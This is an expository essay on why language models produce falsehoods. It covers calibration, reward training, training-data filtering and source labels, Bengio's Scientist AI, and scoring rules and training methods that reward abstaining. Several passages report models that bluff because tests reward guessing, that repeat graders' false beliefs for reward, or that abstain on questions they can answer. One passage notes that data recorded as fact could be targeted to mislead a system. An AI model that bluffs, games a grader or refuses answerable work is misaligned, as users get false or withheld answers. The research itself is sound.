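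*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports results that fit this, using a different measure of confidence. The models stated their confidence as a number, and the median was between 80% and 100% for every model and test. The paper also reports the temperature that would best correct each model's stated confidence, where 1 means no correction and higher values mean more overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, this temperature was 0.97 on science questions but 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Stated confidence may differ from confidence measured by sampling, so the comparison is only suggestive.

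### How a calibrated model states falsehoods

If a calibrated model gives its favored answer a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions, that answer is right on 60 of them, so always giving it produces 40 false answers. Sampling answers according to the model's probabilities does worse, with at most 52 correct answers expected. On the 60 questions where the favored answer is right, a sample is right 60% of the time, which gives 36 correct answers. On the other 40, the true answer has a probability of at most 40%, which adds at most 16.

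A reader who sees only one of the model's answers may not be able to detect this uncertainty. If writers answer such questions without hedging, the model does too, and its uncertainty shows only in how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question. A program could use this variation by drawing 50 answers and abstaining unless most of them agreed.

Calibration therefore doesn't limit how many false statements a model makes. On questions that a small model has learned almost nothing about, its confidence should be low and nearly every answer false. Low confidence warns only of errors that come from gaps in what the model has learned, so there may be no warning when the error is a popular myth.

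### Reward training and step-by-step reasoning

Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. To find out which kind of training caused this, they compared three versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained further to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on people's or graders' preferences between answers, was much less well calibrated.

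The difference arises because training on examples to imitate uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, while preference and reward training generally do not use one. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the best forecast for a question is 60% for one answer and 40% for another. Drawing answers in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52, while always giving the likelier answer gets 0.60. Like the linear score, training for reward therefore pushes confidence in the likelier answer toward 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

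In this example, the share of true answers rises from 52% to 60% even though the model loses calibration. But all 50 samples now agree, so repeated sampling no longer shows which answers are doubtful.

Step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration in base models for another reason. Before working through a hard math problem, a model can't predict which answer it will reach, so it can't adjust its confidence in that answer. On the grade-school problems, reasoning improved the base models' most common answer, which was almost always right. But a substantial share of the samples disagreed with that answer, so the models were underconfident.

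### Tracing an error to its cause

Repeated sampling and the checks that Lin and colleagues used can help explain why a model makes a particular error. The table lists the expected results if the false claim is common in the training text, if the true answer is missing from it, or if the model is too weak to use information it has.

| Test | False claim common in the text | True answer missing | Model too weak |
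|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training text | Many similar passages make the false claim | The true answer appears once or never | The true answer is common, or the prompt determines it |
| Change how often the claims appear | Errors rise and fall with the share of false passages | Repeating the true answer in training removes the error | Little effect |
| Compare model sizes | Larger models may make the error more often | Little effect | Larger models make it less often |
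| Rephrase the question | The same false answer returns | The answer changes, but it also changes without rephrasing | The answer may become correct |
| Draw 50 answers | Many agree on one false answer | The answers scatter | Results vary, often with the true answer among them |

No single test is conclusive. Comparing model sizes is especially weak evidence about myths, because among later base models, larger ones scored better on TruthfulQA. Repeated sampling works best on a base model, because reward training can make a model repeat one guess, which looks like confidence.

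### A myth and an obscure birthday

One could search a model's training text for the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. This requires a model whose training text is public, such as GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained on a collection called the Pile. *Infini-gram mini* describes an index that finds every exact occurrence of a phrase in the Pile and in much larger collections. One could look up "seven years of bad luck", read a sample of the results, and sort them into passages that assert the superstition, mention it in a story, or debunk it. The count would be rough, because an exact search misses other wordings and this index is too slow to search for passages that contain two separate phrases.

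If 60% of the passages that answer such a question assert the superstition, a model that matches its training text should assert it in about 30 of 50 sampled answers. If it does so in 45, the prompt or the way the model generalizes must be adding to the error that comes from the text.

Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3 models of four sizes on the mirror question. The smallest gave an empty answer, the middle two described glass and shattering, and only the largest gave the superstition. They don't report results for a reworded mirror question, but the goldfish example shows what to expect. GPT-3 also answered that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck, but when a control question made the cat white, it answered "I have no comment." This suggests that the black cat answer came from a particular belief in the text, not from a general habit of predicting bad luck.

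Changing how often a misconception appears in the training text takes the most compute of these tests, because it requires training models on altered text. Krestnikov did this on a small scale with rules of algebra, and small models preferred the false solution more often as its share of the training text grew. If the same were true of the mirror superstition, that would be strong evidence that the text causes the error.

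When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests missing information. If a model had no information about the birthday and picked 50 dates uniformly at random, the most common date would usually appear only twice. A real model would favor some dates, but its confidence should still be low. If the 50 samples instead agreed on one wrong date, the next step would be to look for another Adam Kalai with that birthday, or for a website that had copied an error.

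DeepSeek has not published its training text, so the search would again need an open model. If the search found no mention of the date, a larger network trained on the same text should do no better. Adding several documents that state the date and retraining should fix the error. This is consistent with the experiments by Miao and Kearns, whose models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

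If the date appears once or twice in the training data, the error is due partly to the sample and partly to the model. A larger model might memorize the date where a smaller one does not, and more copies would help both. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK can be explained without searching the training data. The word in the prompt determines the answer, so the fault lay in how the model processed it.

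## Remedies that change the text or the prompt

A developer who finds many passages asserting a superstition in the training text can keep log loss as the objective and change the text the model learns to predict. Someone who can't retrain the model can still change the prompt. Either way, a perfect predictor becomes more truthful only if the text it has to match becomes more truthful.

### Filtering and reweighting

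If a developer keeps each text x with probability w(x), the filtered data has a distribution proportional to w(x) · P(x), and the perfect minimizer matches that distribution instead of P(x). Reweighting has the same effect, but the developer repeats favored documents or shows the others less often.

Suppose 60% of the passages that answer some question state the truth and 40% state a myth. A filter that keeps 80% of the true passages and 55% of the false ones keeps 70% of the text. The truth then makes up 0.48/0.70, or 69%, of what remains, so a perfect predictor of the filtered text is right 69% of the time. A filter that kept 90% of the true passages and 10% of the false ones would raise this to 93%.

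Filters for pretraining text usually rate the quality of a document, not the truth of its claims, so they probably resemble the weaker filter. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on public collections of web text. One collection, DCLM, consists of documents that a quality classifier picked from another, RefinedWeb. The model trained on DCLM averaged 55.7% over ten tests, compared with 53.2% for the model trained on RefinedWeb, but it scored slightly lower on TruthfulQA (35.2% against 36.7%). Applying the classifier again and keeping the best 70% of DCLM's documents raised the TruthfulQA score to 37.8%, but so did training on 50% more text without the extra filtering.

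These were single runs, and with 817 test questions, each score has a sampling error of a point or two, so the results don't show whether filtering for quality makes a model more truthful.

A developer could filter individual claims instead of whole documents. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to test this. The researchers take documents about particular subjects, some written by people and some by a model, remove the claims that a filter judges incorrect, and merge the rest into a new training set. They then measure how often models hallucinate after fine-tuning on it. The paper's subtitle reports that models' internal beliefs can improve factuality. Filtering with those beliefs could help with careless errors, but a model that learned a myth in pretraining may well approve it.

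*PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual hallucination to the uneven frequency of facts rather than to false text. In its example, the statement that Brand A's shoes are red appears 1,000 times as often in the training text as the statement that Brand B's are blue. A model may then learn to write "red" after "shoes are", whatever the brand. A perfect predictor would not make this mistake, because the brand determines the color. But ignoring the brand adds only 0.008 nats per sentence to the minimum expected loss, so training does little to correct the mistake.

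If the developer showed the two sentences equally often, ignoring the brand would add 0.69 nats to the loss, almost 90 times as much. But the model would then give "blue" a probability of 50% after an opening that doesn't name the brand, although fewer than one writer in a thousand would continue that way. *PretrainRL* advises against changing the distribution of the text because doing so can introduce new biases, and proposes adding reinforcement learning to pretraining instead.

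### What a filter leaves behind

Even a perfect filter would not eliminate false output. Kalai and colleagues argue that facts that appear only once in the training text would still cause errors. They therefore reject the conjecture, which they call natural, that removing errors from the text and adding abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

Filtering can make more facts rare. Suppose every fact appears in exactly two documents, and a filter keeps 70% of documents without regard to which facts they contain. Both documents survive for 49% of the facts, only one survives for 42%, and neither survives for 9%. The singleton share rises from zero to 0.42/(0.98 + 0.42), or 30%. A developer who filters strictly may therefore reduce errors copied from the text but increase errors about facts that are rare in the filtered text.

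Developers also need a way to recognize falsehoods. They could keep only the claims on which sources agree, but this works well only if the sources make different mistakes. Suppose two independent passages each state the truth 60% of the time, with the other 40% split evenly over ten falsehoods. They agree on the truth 36% of the time and on the same falsehood only 1.6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 96% of cases. If all the errors repeat one myth instead, the passages agree on the myth 16% of the time, and only 69% of agreements are on the truth. If the myth appears 60% of the time and the truth 40%, that share falls to 31%, so filtering this way makes the text less truthful than before.

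Comparing sources thus removes mostly scattered errors. Krestnikov's larger models already resisted these to some extent, and greedy decoding would often remove them anyway. Detecting a shared myth requires information that doesn't depend on how many people repeat it, like the database of biomedical relationships that Alber and colleagues used. A developer with such a database can also check the model's answers against it, as they did, without retraining the model.

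Removing myths has other drawbacks. A crude filter that deletes every page containing "seven years of bad luck" would also delete pages that debunk the superstition. If a filter removes every page by people who believe the Earth is flat, questions that take a flat Earth for granted become very rare in the training text. Log loss then barely constrains how the model answers such questions, though users may still ask them.

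### Labeling the source

Labels let a developer keep unreliable text while distinguishing it from the rest. Suppose 30% of the passages on a question come from a site that states the truth 95% of the time, and 70% come from sites that state it 45% of the time. Without labels, a perfect predictor gives the true answer 60% of the time. If each passage begins with its site's address, the predictor gives the true answer 95% of the time after the reliable site's address and 45% after the others. Using the address lowers its average loss on the answer from 0.67 to 0.54 nats, so minimizing log loss favors distinguishing between the sites.

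However, if a prompt contains no address or other clue, the optimum is still 60%. Labels help a perfect predictor give true answers only if the prompt includes the right one.

Gao's team tested a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows the address of its source site, and the loss counts only the document's tokens. The last 10% uses ordinary text so that the model also works without an address. A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The table gives both models' TruthfulQA scores on prompts without an address.

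| Parameters and training text | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM (half as much text) | 35.2% | 35.0% |

The score rose for all three collections at 1.6 billion parameters but fell at the other three sizes, so truthfulness did not reliably improve. When Gao and colleagues used full page addresses instead of site names, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored only 35.6%.

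A model may also score high on TruthfulQA because it knows less. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% on TruthfulQA after a tenth of its training and 35.2% at the end, while its average over all ten tests rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. A model that had addresses throughout training, without the final stretch of ordinary text, scored 41.0% on TruthfulQA when tested without addresses, but its score on commonsense questions fell from 64.8% to 37.2%.

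The trials do show that labels can change which answers a model favors. On the commonsense questions, this time without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after a trivia site's address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. On TruthfulQA, the address of an invented fact-checking site raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5% to 40.1% and the ordinary model's from 35.2% to 37.1%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on training with labels. Ordinary web text contains many addresses, and the word "fact" may be a clue by itself.

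*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares addresses with two other labels, one for topic and format and one that rates educational value from 0 to 5. Perplexity during training fell faster with addresses. Some of that is expected because knowing the site makes a document easier to predict, so the model may not predict unlabeled text any better. In Gao's main experiment, the MeCo and ordinary models had almost the same perplexity on unlabeled text, 13.3 and 13.2, though their TruthfulQA scores differed by more than three points.

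A rating for educational value seems closer to a rating for truth than an address, which doesn't rate anything, but a well-organized astrology lesson could get a high rating. When Gao's group replaced each address with a random string, the average test score didn't change, which suggests that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same site. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may just organize its text better without learning which groups are good.

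There is still little evidence that models learn which sources to trust. Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li put a special token before synthetic biographies and mixed them with unrelated text. The token helped the model memorize the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li interpreted as learning to recognize a high-quality source. But the experiment had only two sources, and a model can learn that a source is rich in facts worth memorizing without learning that those facts are true. Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced the same year, instead adds an identifier after each document so that people can trace what a model has learned back to its source. This makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to judge whether the source is right.

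### Separating "someone wrote X" from "X"

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more radical change to the text. His design, called Scientist AI, turns most training text into records that somebody made a claim. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a particular website said the Earth is flat on a particular date. The record is true even though the claim is false. If every record is accurate, a perfect predictor can learn from text full of myths and still make only true statements about who wrote what.

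But users mostly want to know whether X is true, and the records seldom contain the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the first paper on the design, treats the truth of X as a possible hidden cause of the record "someone wrote X". Other causes, such as the author's intentions, may explain the record better. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to assign a probability to X being true whenever it explains why someone asserted X.

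This changes the objective as well as the text. Log loss rewards a model for matching how often people write things. The objective for Scientist AI must instead be lowest when the model's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given all the records and some initial assumptions. If most writers repeat a superstition, its posterior can still be low if something other than its truth explains why they repeat it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of many people saying that the Earth is flat. Given everything else known about the planet, the best explanation is that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

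How well this works depends on what the system assumes about writers. Suppose 60 web pages assert a claim and 40 deny it, and a measurement gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the claim is false. At first, the system considers the claim equally likely to be true or false. If it assumes that each page is right 55% of the time, independently of the rest, the pages favor the claim by 55 to 1, and the measurement lowers the claim's probability to 73%. If the system assumes instead that the 60 pages copied one source and the 40 copied another, equally unreliable one, the pages cancel out and the probability is about 5%. The pages and the measurement are the same in both cases, so the system needs additional evidence about how people came to write the pages.

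Bengio and colleagues argue that such evidence will usually be available. One fact can explain measurements, translations, and statements by many people in different places, so a model that includes the fact should describe the data more compactly than one that treats each statement separately. They present this as an assumption to test. It is plausible for the shape of the Earth, which affects many observations, but much less plausible for an obscure historical anecdote that everyone copied from the same book.

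Scientist AI could also avoid some errors that arise even when all of the text is true. For a stranger's birthday, it would give each date a probability of about 1/365 instead of stating one as fact. For a patient whose temperature nobody has measured, it would estimate how likely each reading is, without presenting any of them as a measurement. In both cases, the output would show what is unknown. Bengio's group uses "honest" in this sense, and accepts that an honest posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting assumptions are bad.

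The hardest part may be ensuring that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning. Outside mathematics and science, the system would rarely see the truth of a claim directly, so it might learn to use "X is true" for "well-informed people say X". That meaning would explain most of the text almost as well and agree with the measurements nearly everywhere. Truth probes have the same problem, since they can succeed by finding the answer that reliable authors give. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, cites this drift in meaning as a possible difficulty and can't completely rule it out. The 2026 paper argues in response that a variable with the wrong meaning would not fit all of the related evidence. It suggests testing whether the system's probabilities stay the same when someone rephrases or translates a claim, and whether they differ between "X" and "someone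 said X".

So far the case for Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

### Who decides what the system treats as fact?

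A small part of the training data would consist of facts that aren't attributed to a speaker. Bengio and colleagues reserve this form for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Everything else counts as somebody's claim, and Bengio includes claims in scientific papers. A moral statement such as "torture is wrong" would appear only as a particular person's statement, so the people who prepare the data don't have to decide whether it is true.

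The published examples don't follow this rule strictly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. It is true, but people concluded it from many studies, and it is not itself a measurement, a program's output or a proof. The 2026 paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and allows the designers to treat some scientific statements as facts. Somebody must therefore decide when the evidence for a conclusion is strong enough to treat it as a fact.

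Even a measurement usually reaches the training text through a person. A nurse who writes a temperature in a hospital note, for example, may have misread the thermometer. In automatic logs, the instrument itself may be wrong.

If the designers record a true conclusion as somebody's claim, the system can still infer from other evidence that it is true, but if they record a false conclusion as fact, the system conditions on it as certain, and no later evidence can lower its probability. This is a good reason to treat most text as claims, as the 2026 paper recommends. It also makes the small part recorded as fact an attractive target for anyone who wants to mislead the system. When an audience member raised this risk at Bengio's 2025 talk, Bengio replied that the designers would be very careful to use the factual form only for data they knew to be true. The 2026 paper assumes that nobody has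 chosen the data to produce a particular effect.

### Prompting for a reliable author

A prompt can shift a model toward reliable authors without changing the training text. In the earlier example, careful writers state the truth 90% of the time and credulous writers 30%. If a prompt raises the probability of a careful writer from 50% to 90%, a perfect predictor states the truth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, of the time, up from 60%. Raising the probability to 99% adds only about 5 more points, because even careful writers are wrong 10% of the time.

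Correct answers in the prompt can be evidence that the writer is careful. In this example, a careful writer is three times as likely as a credulous one to give a true answer, so each true answer triples the odds that the writer is careful. Two true answers raise the probability from 50% to 90%. But a careful writer is only a seventh as likely as a credulous one to give a false answer, so a single false answer after those two would lower it to 56%.

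Questions that nearly everyone answers correctly give much weaker clues about whether a writer is careful. If careful writers get ordinary trivia right 95% of the time and credulous writers 90% of the time, five correct answers raise the probability that the writer is careful only from 50% to 57%. This may be one reason GPT-3 repeated so many misconceptions on TruthfulQA even though its prompt contained five correct trivia answers.

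Answers that reject myths should work better, and they did when Joshi and colleagues put truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions in Alpaca's prompt. Alpaca's answers to other questions improved substantially with twenty examples, but not with ten. Alpaca evidently needed more evidence than a perfect predictor would in the two-author example, but real authors don't divide so neatly into two types. As with fine-tuning, some of the improvement may have come from answering "no" more often.

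A prompt can also name a source. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Weller and colleagues found that adding words such as "according to Wikipedia" improves a model's performance. But a phrase that claims reliability, such as "the real truth about vaccines", may be more common among credulous writers. A user therefore has to choose words that reliable authors use, which may differ from words that describe a reliable author.

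### Knowledge that no author had

The mixture formula sets a limit on what this kind of prompting can achieve. It averages the probabilities P_i(y | x) that different authors would answer y after the prompt x, so the result can't exceed the largest of them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(i | x) · P_i(y | x) ≤ the largest P_i(y | x) of any author.

If no author would give the correct answer more than once in a million times, no choice of weights can make a perfect predictor give it more often than that. This limit applies when nobody has found a proof, when even careful writers believe a superstition, and when the best authors lack an observation, such as when a model imitates a careful nurse who hasn't yet taken the patient's temperature.

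Bengio similarly objects that asking a model for a different persona still yields "what a person would say". A real model may do better than the formula allows by combining facts from several authors, but choosing a better author for it to imitate does not produce the new answer.

A prompt can get around the limit by supplying the missing information, as the patient's chart did for the hospital note, but the answer is then only as reliable as that information. If a prompt quotes a public register that gives the wrong date of birth for a stranger, a perfect predictor will usually copy the mistake, as nearly any author would.

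## Remedies that change what is rewarded

Log loss does not measure whether text is true, so a developer who wants to reward truth has to check each answer against the facts, or against a grader's judgment of them. Developers can do this in post-training and in the tests they use to compare models.

### Scoring the answer to an uncertain question

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, and given everything a model has learned, A is 60% likely to be right. Of the people who write about the question, 98% know the answer and state it without hedging, and 2% write "I don't know". The model's best forecast of the text is 58.8% for A, 39.2% for B and 2% for "I don't know", with an expected log loss of 0.76 nats. If it instead gave "I don't know" 90% and split the rest between A and B in the same ratio, its expected loss would be 2.92 nats. Log loss therefore rewards the model for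 writing as confidently as people who know the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose a score that depends on whether the answer is right. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If A is 60% likely to be right, answering A has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. If A were 90% likely to be right, the expected score would be 0.6. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

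The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They therefore suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Setting t to zero gives ordinary accuracy, which awards one point for a correct answer and zero for either an error or an abstention. A guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

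Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favor bluffing. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points out of 10 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could include "I don't know". Since developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, the researchers argue that the tests help hallucination persist through post-training. On this view, adding a few specialized hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing.

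Which of two OpenAI models scores better on SimpleQA's factual questions depends on the scoring rule. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini gets more answers right, but if each error loses a point, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When told in the prompt that abstentions would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from caution rather than from knowing less.

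This comparison is weaker evidence about what drives development. OpenAI released the more cautious GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues show that most tests reward guessing, but they do not measure how much this affects the models companies train.

### A trial with and without the scoring stated

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows each model's average scores without and with this check, using accuracy, which doesn't penalize errors, and a second score that subtracts one point for each error.

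| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | One-point penalty, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

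The scores in the first two columns imply that, when the prompt didn't state the rule, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. It also removed some correct answers, so accuracy fell for all four models, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

Kalai and colleagues emphasize that the check improved every score once the prompt stated the rule. But the improvement in accuracy came from a different procedure, used when errors had no penalty, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain. The one-point penalty favored the check even when the prompt did not state the rule. Even without the check, stating the rule raised every model's score under that penalty, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok.

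Without the check, all four models were so overconfident that they scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalty for an error is 3 or 9 points. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. The check also can't detect an error that a model makes both times, as it might with a popular myth.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models did abstain more as the threshold rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that smaller open models mostly do not. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when also told to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". But with that added instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold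 made them abstain slightly less.

A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its chance of being right against the stated penalty. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it, their choices barely depended on the threshold.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a new chat whether the answer was correct. Using questions with known answers, Moon converted the model's replies into probabilities, and kept only answers whose probability exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, the program clearly beat letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But the probabilities have to be right for the questions users ask. When Moon worked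 out the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another about less familiar subjects, the program did worse at 0.75 than abstaining on every question.

Training on stated thresholds has had limited success. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a new threshold for each training example, stated it in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. Wrong answers became less common over training, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which it had not seen in training, it answered only 1% of questions. Asking it to reply in a few words raised this to more than 93%, so its learned caution depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

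### Training with a reward for abstaining

Training for a single fixed threshold has worked better. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards fix the threshold at 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out.

The training method samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An abstention therefore becomes more likely when it is sampled alongside a wrong response, and less likely when it is sampled alongside a correct one. A binary reward that gives −1 to both errors and abstentions almost eliminated abstention in the experiments.

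Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions with retrieved documents. In the last column, the penalty is 3 points per error, which corresponds to a 75% threshold for answering.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, 3-point penalty |
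|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | −82 |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | −58 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | −2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 3 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 strikes the best balance, but they score the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what this reward optimizes. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model trained with the 75% threshold does best, so the best reward in both cases is the one that matches the intended use.

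The share of correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% with the neutral reward, so the model was doing more than replacing errors with abstentions. Without retrieved documents, however, it mostly did replace errors with abstentions. Averaged over four tests, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Rewarding abstention can stop a model from inventing an answer when it never learned the relevant fact, even though rewarding accuracy can't supply that fact.

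This kind of training can fail by making a model abstain on everything. Early in training, a model may be wrong so often that abstaining nearly always gets a higher reward than answering. Once every sampled response is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model has nothing to learn from. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such a collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The models that Wei and colleagues trained evidently did not collapse in this way.

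### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by having the model answer and state its confidence, c. The answer counts as an attempt at every threshold below c and as an abstention at every threshold above it. The reward is a weighted average of the scores at all the thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, with positive weights, a model can't gain by misstating its confidence.

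If the weight at threshold t is 2(1 − t), for example, a correct answer given with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The score is therefore one point for a correct answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. This rule rewards the model for staying calibrated, whereas the usual reward training harms calibration. Unlike log loss, which scores forecasts of what people will write, it scores forecasts of whether the answer is right.

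The point for correctness has to be weighted heavily enough relative to the squared error. If the squared error counted double, an answer with a 20% chance of being right, stated with 20% confidence, would score 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12 on average. The model could score 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore requires correctness to be weighted more heavily than calibration.

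### What fine-tuning teaches a model to say when it doesn't know

Developers can also teach a model to abstain while still using log loss, if the fine-tuning examples depend on what that model knows. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When an example requires a fact that the model never learned, the model can't predict the particular answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such examples. It later gives the same answers to unfamiliar questions.

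They first tested this on multiple-choice questions by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of examples. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were always B or C. Both models favored the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

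The trivia experiment bears more directly on truthfulness. Kang and colleagues trained one model on correct answers to every question. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For a third, they used "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers, and the second increasingly abstained. The third abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

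Admissions of ignorance in web text don't depend on which questions the model can answer correctly, and the third model's examples had the same flaw. Fine-tuning on examples chosen for a particular model removes this flaw, at least on similar questions.

However, the method may not carry over to other subjects. Wei and colleagues tested a version that substituted "I don't know" whenever none of 256 sampled answers was correct. On grade-school math, which was not in the fine-tuning data, this model abstained on 91.3% of problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The model trained with rewards abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

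Kang and colleagues found the same fallback behavior in reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, while abstaining scored −3 in one setup and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, models increasingly guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

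### When the grader is wrong

All of these rewards depend on a person or program to decide which answers are correct. Suppose 90% of graders believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and an accepted answer earns 1 point while a rejected one loses 3. Repeating the superstition then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6, and denying it has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6. A model trained for this reward would maximize its expected score by always repeating the superstition, even if it has learned that the superstition is false, whereas a perfect predictor of the graders' writing would deny it one time in ten.

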